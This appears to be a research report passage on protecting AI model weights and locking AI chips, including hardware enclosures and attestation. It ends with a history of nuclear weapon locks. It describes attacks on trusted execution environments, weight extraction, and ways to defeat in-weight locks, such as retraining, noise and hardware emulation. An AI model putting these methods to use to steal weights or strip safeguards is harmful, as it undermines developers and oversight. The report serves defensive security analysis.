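Revoking a key does not stop someone from using a decrypted copy of the model weights, because that copy needs no key. It also does not stop someone who has both the encrypted file and a stolen copy of the key. Encrypting the model again under a new key protects the new file, but the old key can still decrypt the old file.

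Some designs don't let the developer refuse access later. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a system for small devices in which the developer encrypts the model's key in a package that only one device can open. The device stores this package and uses it whenever it loads the model. The package's published format includes the key and the identity of the permitted application but no expiry date, so an owner could keep loading the model indefinitely without contacting the developer.

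### The cost on current accelerators

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential computing slows down a server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200s, accelerators from the Blackwell generation. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same machine, disks and model files. Their main results, published in June 2026, were:

| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one accelerator, with patched software | Under 1% |
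| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four accelerators | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight accelerators | About 3% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10–13% |
| Running a model on one accelerator, with a common software package as shipped | 35–39% |

The differences arise because protection slows communication but barely affects arithmetic. Each command from the central processor to the accelerator normally takes about 3.5 microseconds, and encryption adds about 12. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, with 181 commands, protection increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. Bundling helps training much less, because the accelerators continually exchange large amounts of encrypted data.

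Jain and colleagues cite a performance loss of 10 to 20% and say that most models now run without this protection. Poor configuration probably explains much of the gap. Asad and Grunseid initially measured a 16% loss on a workload where the real loss was 2%, because earlier tests had left the accelerator in a bad state.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company with an apparent interest in a low figure, although they say Nvidia has reported similar results. They also tested only one server, whose eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory. A larger model would need connections between servers, and the study does not measure the overhead of encrypting those connections. If their figure holds, cost is no longer a strong reason to leave a running model unprotected when it fits on one server. But protecting a training run that uses $100 million of computing would cost the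 developer over $10 million more.

### What current accelerators leave exposed

Asad and Grunseid assumed that these systems are secure. They write that weights stay encrypted even in the accelerator's memory, but Jain and colleagues say that the memory holds them unencrypted and that the hardware only restricts which software may read them. Jain and colleagues' account is more convincing, because Asad and Grunseid describe in detail only the encryption on the connections to and between accelerators. Jain and colleagues also give a reason for leaving the memory unencrypted: the accelerator reads the weights at every step, and decrypting them each time would be too slow.

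Someone who can attach instruments to the hardware might therefore read the weights without breaking any encryption. Jain and colleagues built CloakLM, which scatters the weights around the memory and shuffles their order, so that a raw copy of the memory is jumbled. It works on existing accelerators and barely slows them. But an attacker who controls the operating system can find out where the weights are stored, and Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder rather than impossible.

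In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set a much higher goal. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop a great power, the strongest attacker on RAND's scale. At this level, accelerators should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer, taps the cables and physically attacks the chip.

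In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues identify three gaps in current accelerators. In one, Blackwell accelerators depend on the central processor's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory and verify their code, so an attacker who defeats the central processor's protection may also defeat the accelerator's. They want the accelerator to isolate its own memory and verify its own code.

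Another gap is the lack of protection against physical attacks. The draft would require tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where the weights are readable, as well as around the small circuit that stores the keys.

The remaining gap is that an attacker who controls the host computer might arrange individually harmless operations in an order that sends the weights out, even if the accelerator runs only signed operations. Chip firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, as the research design Ascend-CC does. Developers could also merge many small operations into larger ones and check that each merged operation is safe, which would not require the chipmaker's help.

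Most of these changes have to wait for new chips, but one of the draft's strongest protections does not depend on the accelerator. It would keep every machine that handles readable weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network within a single facility, and physically limit how fast data can leave.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is enough for about 25,000 tokens of text per second, but a thief using the whole connection would need 231 days to extract the weights. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 first would reduce this to 58 days, with some loss of quality. A thief who used only half the connection, to avoid interrupting normal traffic, would need twice as long.

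The limit works because a model is far larger than the text it needs to send out. This is more likely to be true for a company using a model in its own research, the draft's main concern, than for a public service with hundreds of millions of users. The limit also makes it difficult to train a model across several sites. Staff would have to move larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices, which the draft concedes might make such training infeasible.

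### A sealed module for weights

The security of a trusted execution environment depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights, runs the model and outputs only the results. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy its memory.

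The module's processor would perform only the operations needed to run a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. One section of memory would hold the weights and accept them only once. Another would hold requests, intermediate results and answers, and fixed circuits would prevent weights from passing into it. A separate monitor would check for invalid operations, and a tamper-responsive enclosure would erase the contents if someone tried to open it. Before loading a model, the developer would use an attestation to check that the module was genuine.

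Commercial sealed modules for cryptographic keys contain fairly simple circuits, but a module for model weights has to enclose the equivalent of a whole accelerator. Any sealed accelerator is hard to cool, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also points to the fast connections between chips as a difficulty, because they have to cross the enclosure's wall.

A large model makes both problems worse. If each module had the B200's 183 gigabytes of usable memory, a 2-terabyte model would need 11 modules. They would have to exchange data throughout every calculation, so each would need fast encrypted connections through its wall. All 11 could instead go inside one enclosure, but it would have to get rid of about 13 kilowatts of heat, at the 1,200 watts per accelerator that Petrie and Aarne give for current hardware. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that encrypted connections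 add an acceptable overhead when running a model, so separate modules look more practical.

Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Tamper resistance is only one part of the module, and they expect the complete device to be several years from production. The estimates are also hard to check, because the current US standard for such devices was not written with state attackers in mind and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

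Gekker and colleagues note that someone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards with a fairly small amount of extra training. Restricting the module to inference (running a finished model) would also block this. But developers would still have to train the model on other machines, where its weights would need some other protection. And a thief who took a whole module would have a working model unless the module also required a licence.

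### Tying weights to one device

It may be possible to protect model weights on an ordinary device by making the weights useless anywhere else. One method is to disguise the weights and have protected hardware hold the secret needed to use them. Mao and colleagues' Amulet system does this on devices whose protected memory is too small for a whole model.

In simplified form, one step of a model multiplies its weights *W* by an input *x*. The protected area chooses two secret random matrices, *P* and *Q*, and places the disguised weights *PWQ* in ordinary memory. For each request, it replaces *x* with *Q*⁻¹*x*. The accelerator multiplies these and gets *PWx*, because *Q* and its inverse cancel. The protected area then removes *P* to recover the correct answer, *Wx*, so the accelerator does nearly all the computation without holding *W*.

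Amulet extends this to whole models, so each request passes through the protected area only twice, on the way in and on the way out. Mao and colleagues tested it on models ranging from an image classifier to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The protected models took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones, but ran 8 to 9 times faster than models run entirely inside the protected area. The device cannot produce an answer without the protected area, so the software there could also check for a current licence at every request.

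Mao and colleagues offer a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, but caution is reasonable because earlier schemes failed. With one of these, ShadowNet, other researchers recovered information about the weights from statistical patterns in the disguised numbers or in how the device used its protected memory. An owner can observe both without opening the chip.

Tessera uses standard encryption instead of a disguise. The weights stay encrypted in the device's main memory, and a circuit decrypts them as they enter the AI processor. Naskar showed the need for protection by recovering every weight of three small models from an unprotected Nvidia Jetson, a compact computer for robots and similar machines. The attack required administrator rights but no software flaw. Naskar projects that Tessera would reduce memory speed by only 1.6%, but nobody has made the chip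 yet, and the design does not try to resist an owner who opens the chip or disturbs its voltage.

A device can also derive the key from its own physical quirks, so that nobody has to store or deliver one. Clifford and colleagues tried using the number of clock cycles a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly as the key. This count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. They transformed the weights so that a wrong guess still produces normal-looking numbers, which forces a thief to run the model to test each guess. At one second per test, trying every value would take 12 days on one machine, or about three hours on 100. Anyone with the right type of processor can measure the count instead of guessing it, and two of Nvidia's graphics cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same value.

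A better fingerprint comes from the values that memory cells happen to hold when the power comes on. These values differ between chips and are random enough that guessing them is infeasible. Clifford and colleagues assume that the thief has the file but not the authorised device, and they warn that none of their methods provides security on its own. A fingerprint can prevent an outsider from using a stolen file, but it offers little protection against the device's owner.

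### Models built into silicon

A manufacturer can build the weights into the chip, as the company Taalas does, so that there is no separate file. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) compares such chips to the cartridges of old game consoles and estimates that extracting a model would cost 25 times as much as copying weights stored as software.

This is a useful obstacle to casual theft, but a thief pays only once for a file that anyone can then copy. If copying the weights from ordinary memory cost $20,000, for example, extracting them from silicon would cost $500,000. That is within the budget of the criminal groups on RAND's scale and trivial for a state.

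The main attraction of these chips is efficiency. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that stores weights in the chip's metal wiring, and puts its energy efficiency at more than 1,000 times that of Nvidia's H100. But a new model needs a new chip. *Exstill* (2026) proposes building only the model's architecture into the silicon and loading the weights separately. The owner can then update the model, but the weights are again a file that someone can copy.

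A built-in model also has no decryption key for the developer to withhold. Whoever holds the chip can use the model for as long as the chip works, unless the maker adds a licence check.

### Locks inside the weights

A developer can train a lock into the model itself instead of relying on hardware. A password-locked model performs well only when the user's request includes a secret phrase, and otherwise gives deliberately weak answers. The lock is part of the weights, so it still applies if they are stolen. But a thief can train the model further, and locks of this kind have generally resisted this poorly, because the hidden ability is still in the weights.

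Clifford and colleagues tested a related lock in detail. It makes a model fail if someone adapts it to run efficiently on unauthorised hardware, for instance by pruning, which means removing a proportion of the weights. They trained each model to minimise

*L*(authorised) + λ(ε − *L*(unauthorised))²

where *L* is the model's error in each setting. The first term keeps the error low in the authorised setting. The second pushes the error in the unauthorised setting towards a high target, ε, and λ determines how much this matters. One image classifier kept its 93% accuracy in the authorised setting but fell to 10% when pruned, no better than guessing among its ten categories.

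The researchers then attacked their own locks, with full access to the weights and the training data. When they locked a model with half its weights removed, retraining restored most of its accuracy after about five passes through the data. With only 5% or 25% removed, retraining never fully restored it. Locked language models recovered about as easily as an ordinary pruned model learns the same task. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the performance with far less computation than retraining.

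A thief can also avoid the lock by imitating the authorised hardware in software. When Clifford and colleagues did this with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, the model ran at about half speed. The thief would need roughly twice as many chips, which might discourage a small business but not a well-funded project.

These models were small, and a thief without suitable training data would have more difficulty. The results still suggest that a lock inside the weights is best used as an extra obstacle, with encryption or protected hardware as the main defence.

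### Beyond the reach of a weight lock

Locks don't help once a developer has published a model's weights, and setting conditions for downloading them is a weak substitute. Clifford and colleagues mention that weights from Meta's Llama family leaked even though users had to accept terms before downloading them.

Someone can also imitate a model without touching its weights. In distillation, the imitator sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Locks can work perfectly and still not prevent this, because the imitator is using the model normally. Mao and colleagues leave such attacks out of Amulet's goals for this reason.

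Developers can make imitation harder by hiding the model's reasoning, giving less detail about the alternatives it considered, adding noise to its answers or blocking suspicious patterns of questions. Most of these measures also make the model less useful to honest customers. Gekker and colleagues say that imitation remains an unsolved problem for many uses, and that secure weight modules cannot achieve their full purpose until someone solves it.

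Finally, another developer can train a comparable model independently. No lock on the original weights can prevent this, although protecting the research behind them may delay it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore include research and software among the assets an AI company should protect. Imitation and independent training both need accelerators, so a lock on chips could still restrict them. It would do less to restrict the use of published weights, because a scheme aimed at large clusters may not affect a single copy of a model running on a few chips.

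## Laboratory tests of chip security

Nobody has built the chip locks or sealed weight modules described so far, so researchers have attacked protected processors already on sale, whose parts these locks would reuse. In autumn 2025 two groups broke the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing about $1,000 or less. The results matter most for locks on model weights, because a developer's key server checks attestations from these processors before releasing a key.

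### Attacks on server memory

A server processor encrypts the protected data it keeps in ordinary memory modules. All three attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks to the same weakness, which is that identical data stored at the same address always encrypts to the same result until the key changes. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

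Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the cheapest attack, Battering RAM, which exposed protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven said the attack's interposer cost less than 50 euros and warned that maintenance staff with limited access to a server's motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on older Intel servers and cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). SC Media reported in *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* that the attack extracted a machine's attestation key in 45 minutes or less.

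The same group then attacked current servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They used second-hand equipment costing under $1,000 to take the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign false attestations for software running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. The attack requires control of both the hardware and the operating system, which a server's owner already has.

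A key server that accepted such attestations would send the key for a model's weights to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this deception on blockchain services and small AI applications, not on a leading AI developer's systems. A chip that only checks licences is less exposed because it holds no secret, but an authoriser that uses attestations to decide which chips get a licence could be deceived in the same way.

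### Why the makers' reply fails against an owner

Intel responded to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with an interposer, and it declined to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel repeated this position for the newer attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix because physical attacks fall outside its threat model, the list of attacks a maker commits to resisting.

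This answer is reasonable for a cloud customer, who fears malicious software or a dishonest administrator and relies on the cloud company to guard the building. A fix would also be difficult. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write to memory but covered only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped that variation when it extended protection to a terabyte on servers, and it told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption on current processors.

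The reply fails when the adversary is the chip's owner, who controls the building and can work undisturbed. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks that accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is. Some of these networks have since begun to accept only processors known to be in secure locations. An AI developer could likewise release its weights only to listed machines in guarded data centres. But a regulator that distrusts the owner would need its own inspectors or guards.

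Business considerations also partly determine which attacks a company defends against. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw in AMD's security processor that AMD chose to fix in December 2025, even though the attack required physical access and was officially out of scope.

Nvidia promises somewhat more than Intel and AMD. Its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against interposers among the company's goals and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But it leaves encryption of the server's main memory to the makers of the central processor, which do not promise protection against interposers. TEE.fail exploited that gap two months after Nvidia updated the white paper.

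### A look inside the H100

An accelerator's own memory is harder to reach than a server's because it is inside the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) confirms that the H100 does not encrypt this memory. It also says that the H100's successor, the B100, does, which would contradict Jain and colleagues' account, but it did not test a B100. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention encrypted links between Blackwell chips but not encrypted memory, so it remains unclear whether the B100 encrypts its memory.

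In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined the H100's security processors with the access of someone who controls the host computer's software. They tried to read more than four million locations in the chip's control registers. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of the registers do.

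Gu and colleagues also studied six routes that data takes between the central processor and the accelerator. Five exposed some information or left control signals unprotected. On one of these five, the contents of commands stayed encrypted, but an attacker could see when the computer issued them and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. The researchers could not assess the sixth route because Nvidia keeps the software closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

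None of this gave them the chip's private key or let them run unsigned firmware, but they did not try to open the chip. They note that an attacker who probes inside such a densely layered package is likely to destroy it.

### Opening one chip or all of them

The cost of unlocking *N* chips is

*F* + *N* × *c*

where *F* is the cost of developing the attack and *c* is the cost of carrying it out on each chip. Fitting an interposer is a per-chip attack, because someone has to open every machine. In an all-chip attack, *c* is close to zero. Stealing an authoriser's signing key is one example. Another would be a flaw in a chip's permanent start-up code. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators start from code in read-only memory, so Nvidia could not repair a flaw there in chips it had already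 sold.

Software attacks also take few resources to repeat. heise online's *GPUBreach* describes a 2026 attack that uses software alone to disturb an Nvidia graphics processor's memory and gives the attacker full control of the host computer. The attack did not target the security processor.

An attack on one chip can compromise all chips if that chip holds a secret that works elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues needed physical access to one Intel machine, but the key they took could sign false attestations for any processor. Intel could revoke that key once it learned of the theft, and an authoriser might notice thousands of machines using the same identity. The Secret Network, a blockchain system, was more vulnerable because all its validating machines shared one master key. The researchers obtained that key by attacking a single machine, which exposed the whole network.

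### Unlocking 10,000 chips

Petrie claims that thousands of independent security blocks reverse the attacker's usual advantage of needing to succeed only once. To test this, suppose an attacker wants 10,000 unlocked accelerators worth $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. Developing any attack costs $10 million, labour and equipment cost $50 an hour, and the attacker discovers that a chip is ruined only after finishing work on it. The 45 minutes in the table comes from WireTap, and everything else is assumed.

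| Assumed lock and attack | Total cost |
|---|---|
| One check per chip; 45 minutes' work on each chip | $10.4 million |
| 10,000 blocks per chip; one minute on each block; no damage | $93 million |
| The same, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage at each block, which ruins the chip | $752 million |
| The same chance of damage, but the chip still works with up to three damaged blocks | $101 million |
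| 10,000 blocks with a shared flaw; 45 minutes' work on each chip | $10.4 million |

If any damage ruins the chip, the blocks greatly help the defender. Each chip has a 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, chance of surviving, so the attacker has to buy about 27,000 chips to end up with 10,000. A smuggler wouldn't spend $752 million to unlock chips worth $300 million, although Petrie's $1 billion adversary could afford to. If the chance of damage at each block were 2 in 10,000, the cost would rise to about $2.5 billion.

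Most of this advantage disappears if the chip can do without three of its blocks, because 98% of chips then survive. This concern is realistic because chipmakers routinely switch off faulty units and sell the rest of the chip. The H100 uses only 132 of the 144 main processing units in its full design. The blocks therefore need to control functions that the chip cannot bypass. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that defeating a majority would be enough.

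If all 10,000 blocks share a flaw, defeating them takes an attacker no more effort than defeating a single check. Petrie's claim therefore holds only for attacks that must defeat each block separately.

### What a sealed enclosure has to pass

The best-tested physical protection is on small devices that store cryptographic keys. Their makers can have them certified under FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection beyond production-quality parts. A Level 4 device must detect penetration of its enclosure from any direction and immediately erase the secrets inside. It must also protect itself when the voltage or temperature leaves the normal range, since attackers can change either to cause errors.

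Accredited laboratories check a device against these requirements, which is valuable but less demanding than having a skilled team spend a year trying to break in. The validation level also matters. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* announces that the H100 has a FIPS 140 validation, but that fact alone gives a buyer little information about whether the chip can resist attacks by its owner.

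An accelerator is hard to seal because of its heat and fast connections, which are minor problems for a key-storage card. A card powered by a computer's expansion slot gets at most 75 watts, one-sixteenth of what a current accelerator can use, so it can be encased in solid resin. It also sends only short messages, whereas accelerators exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. An accelerator's temperature also changes sharply with its workload, so it is difficult to set a temperature alarm that catches an attack without destroying an honest owner's chip.

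If the accelerator's attestation depends on the central processor, as in Nvidia's system, the enclosure also has to cover the server's memory, or the owner can still use an interposer.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list tamper-proof server enclosures among the problems that still need research in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They warn that states may have to replace insecure AI chips before they can rely on built-in security features. They think separate monitoring devices could be the best way to adapt existing chips, but that features built into the chip could ultimately leave the smallest margins of error.

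### When the cryptography ages

Petrie's design wires the authoriser's public key permanently into the chip. This stops an attacker from substituting another key, but also stops the authoriser from replacing the key if someone steals the matching private key. A designer could include spare public keys, though these would not help if someone broke the signature method itself.

A firmware lock is only partly better. Its maker can change the authoriser's key with an update, but the chip checks that update with the maker's own key, which is usually permanent. Anyone who could forge the maker's signature could install firmware with no licence check. Attestation has a similar weakness, because Nvidia burns each H100's identity key into the chip during manufacture.

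The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do not show that anyone can forge a chip licence. The companies did not name any affected algorithm, and a flaw in a method for encrypting data need not affect signatures. The announcement also does not undermine licensing in general, since a chip could use the newer US post-quantum standards, which the companies said were unaffected.

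It weakens the case for relying on one older algorithm for a chip's whole life. Both companies responded by planning to switch to the newer standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. A chip designed that year with a fixed algorithm would still have it in the mid-2030s, and AI systems may find more weaknesses by then.

The newer signatures are larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the US standards, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method. Renewing the licences for 10,000 blocks would require about 24 megabytes per chip instead of 0.64. A data centre could easily handle this, but the checking circuits would also be larger, which is a more serious problem when there are thousands of them.

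Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of block would limit the damage if someone broke one algorithm. Suppose half the blocks in the $752 million example used the broken algorithm. The attacker could forge licences for those and would have to attack only the other 5,000 physically, which would reduce the cost to about $270 million. That is slightly less than the chips are worth, so the lock would no longer deter a smuggler.

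### From one bench to thousands of machines

Specialists carried out the successful 2025 attacks on particular machines. The TEE.fail equipment could monitor only one of a server's many memory channels, and the researchers first had to work out how the server arranged its data. They had no reason to repeat the attack on thousands of machines, so their results don't provide the failure rate that the example above depends on.

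The cost of an attack can also fall quickly after it first succeeds. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* described how to extract confidential data from two programs protected by an Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues, citing that paper, put the equipment cost at around $170,000. Some blockchain companies had dismissed such attacks as too expensive to worry about. The cost fell below $1,000 within about five years, and an accelerator can easily stay in use that long.

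The lack of a published break is weak evidence that a chip is secure, especially when outsiders cannot inspect its firmware. Academic researchers have had decades to study Intel's and AMD's processors but only a few years to study protected accelerators. Gu and colleagues also deliberately left out the physical attacks an owner would most likely try. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that can withstand even states, and a state that had already broken into an H100 would probably keep it secret.

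## Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) since the early 1960s, so PALs have a much longer record than any lock on an AI chip. American officials first wanted them because they had little physical control over weapons stationed with allies.

### A sentry on the runway

In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in Europe, with the weapons physicist Harold Agnew as a consultant. They found aircraft carrying fully working nuclear weapons on runways in Germany and Turkey, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry at the German airfield what he would do if the pilot took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

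Stein and Feaver tell this story in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, and a declassified hearing supports the substance. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), told a closed session that the weapons had in practice passed to friendly nations and that the US kept "just a token custody". He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which local officers seized the weapons. The last fear was reasonable, since according to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, France set off a bomb in Algeria, supposedly as a test, to keep it from rebel generals.

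In a January 1961 memo, Agnew proposed putting a small coded receiver deep inside each weapon, with a cable to a socket on the outside. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until it got the right signal. To bypass it, someone would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together.

On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, presents it as a response to the crisis.

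Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do: stop one mentally ill person, satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis, and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner ordered the list by technical difficulty and thought existing measures already dealt with part of the first problem, although the textbook chapter emphasises its place at the top. Seizure was the hardest problem. Wiesner wrote that to prevent the use of a seized weapon, engineers would have to develop one that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

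Wiesner gave Kennedy five options for installing the locks already available:

| Weapons to be locked | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs on allied alert aircraft | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
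| The same, plus US forces' NATO weapons outside Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| The same, plus US forces' weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the last. If the textbook chapter's figure of 7,000 weapons is right, the locks would cost about $3,300 each.

### Longer codes and fewer guesses

The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half the code. Electromechanical locks followed, and codes grew from four digits to six and eventually 12. They stopped there because the weapons laboratories had found that people could not use longer codes under battlefield conditions.

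A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations. Someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in less than three hours, whereas a 12-digit code would take over 300,000 years. Later locks disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The limit is not public, but if a six-digit lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. A short code can be adequate if the lock reliably counts the guesses.

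Designers also had to decide how many weapons should share a code. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that a technician who opened a weapon for maintenance might learn its code, so using one code everywhere was unacceptable. But the president needed to unlock many weapons with one order. Designers therefore gave each small batch its own code, derived from a master code in a way that nobody could reverse. US systems now use public-key cryptography for this. Petrie's proposal to give batches of AI chips separate keys would limit the damage from a stolen key in much the same way.

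Later PALs accept several codes. One might unlock a selected group of weapons, while another gives a realistic response in a training exercise without unlocking anything.

### Making a bypass ruin the weapon

A longer code does not stop someone who bypasses the lock. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory decided to work on making the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than trying to build an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this was possible. Later six-digit and 12-digit PALs use this idea, so an attempt to bypass one disables the weapon until a weapons plant rebuilds it.

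A self-disabling weapon only has to detect an attack and act before the thief reaches the parts that matter, whereas an indestructible lock would have to withstand every tool for as long as the thief kept the weapon. It helps that nuclear weapons are hard to set off even on purpose. Computers Are Bad's *nuclear safety* (2023) points out that the explosives have to detonate with extremely precise timing, so the designer has many ways to make a weapon fail. The tamper-responsive enclosures proposed for AI chips apply the same principle of detecting an attack and responding before it succeeds.

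The designers set a very demanding target. Stein and Feaver reported an official belief that a thief without the code could not detonate one of these weapons, even with a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory. Nobody has published tests that confirm this. Admiral Gerald Miller made a more modest claim to Congress in 1976, saying that PALs were there to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation.

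The target has to be high because a thief needs only one working weapon. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, designers assume that a government behind such a theft would sacrifice several bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. If a thief stole ten weapons and had a 10% chance with each, the chance of at least one success would be 65%. Someone with 10,000 locked accelerators and the same success rate would get about 1,000 working chips, far short of the 10,000 that Petrie's design aims to prevent. A chip lock can therefore be useful even if it fails at a rate that would be unacceptable in a nuclear weapon's lock.

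Self-destruction also has to be thorough. When engineers tested a control device from an airborne command post, chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion meant to destroy them. The engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts more than a millimetre apart, so that no surviving fragment would hold a whole key.

### Accidents and adversaries

Nuclear weapons also have locks that guard against accidents rather than theft. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) distinguishes safety features, which keep accidents from becoming disasters, from control features, which prevent deliberate misuse. Some parts serve both purposes.

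A missile warhead may be designed so that it cannot arm until its sensors detect the acceleration of a launch. This prevents an explosion if a truck carrying the warhead catches fire, but it does not guard against an unauthorised launch. Other safety parts, called strong links, block electricity from reaching the detonators until they receive a special pattern of signals. Weak links are essential parts that fail early in a fire or crash, so that the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the strong links give way.

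The special pattern typically has 24 steps with two possibilities at each, so a random electrical disturbance has about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching it. But the pattern is usually unclassified, so it offers no protection against someone who looks it up. A PAL code may be much shorter and still protect better against a thief, because it is secret. Computer engineers make a similar distinction between a checksum, which detects accidental damage to a file, and a digital signature, which detects forgery.

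The difference also affects how engineers can measure success. The safety standard for US warheads requires the chance of accidental arming in abnormal conditions, such as a lightning strike, to be less than one in a million. Designers meet it with two independent strong links, each with a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The one-in-a-million figure does not estimate a thief's chance of success, because a thief would look for the weaker link.

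Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate safeguards can understate the risk even when nobody is attacking. In 2007 a US Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and the weapons were missing for 36 hours. Five separate checks should have caught the mistake. If each check independently had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, all five would fail once in 100,000 times. But people relied on one another's checks and skipped their own, and the airmen had replaced the procedure with an informal checklist. Petrie's calculations for thousands of security blocks on a chip depend on a similar assumption of independence.

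### Always and never

Political leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when they order their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without authority. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. They add a third requirement, strict civilian control, which can make the conflict worse.

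A PAL that needs a code from a distant headquarters favours "never", because troops cannot use their weapons if the enemy destroys the headquarters or cuts its communications. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces, warned the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that introducing a lock too quickly could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". His concern was justified, since the committee had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The committee had recommended the locks, but it too objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships.

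Wiesner answered that the government could decide how far down the chain of command to keep the codes, and in an emergency could give them to the American custodian beside each weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as one without a lock, but no better protected. Elliott describes the same trade-off. If only one headquarters has the codes, losing that headquarters could make the whole stockpile useless, but each additional person who has them might leak or misuse them.

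The president could also authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if communications failed. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had this authority. As Feaver and Geers explain, the authority would have been worthless if a coded lock could stop the commanders from using it, so each of them needed to have everything required to give a valid launch order. A lock could therefore restrain only the people below them.

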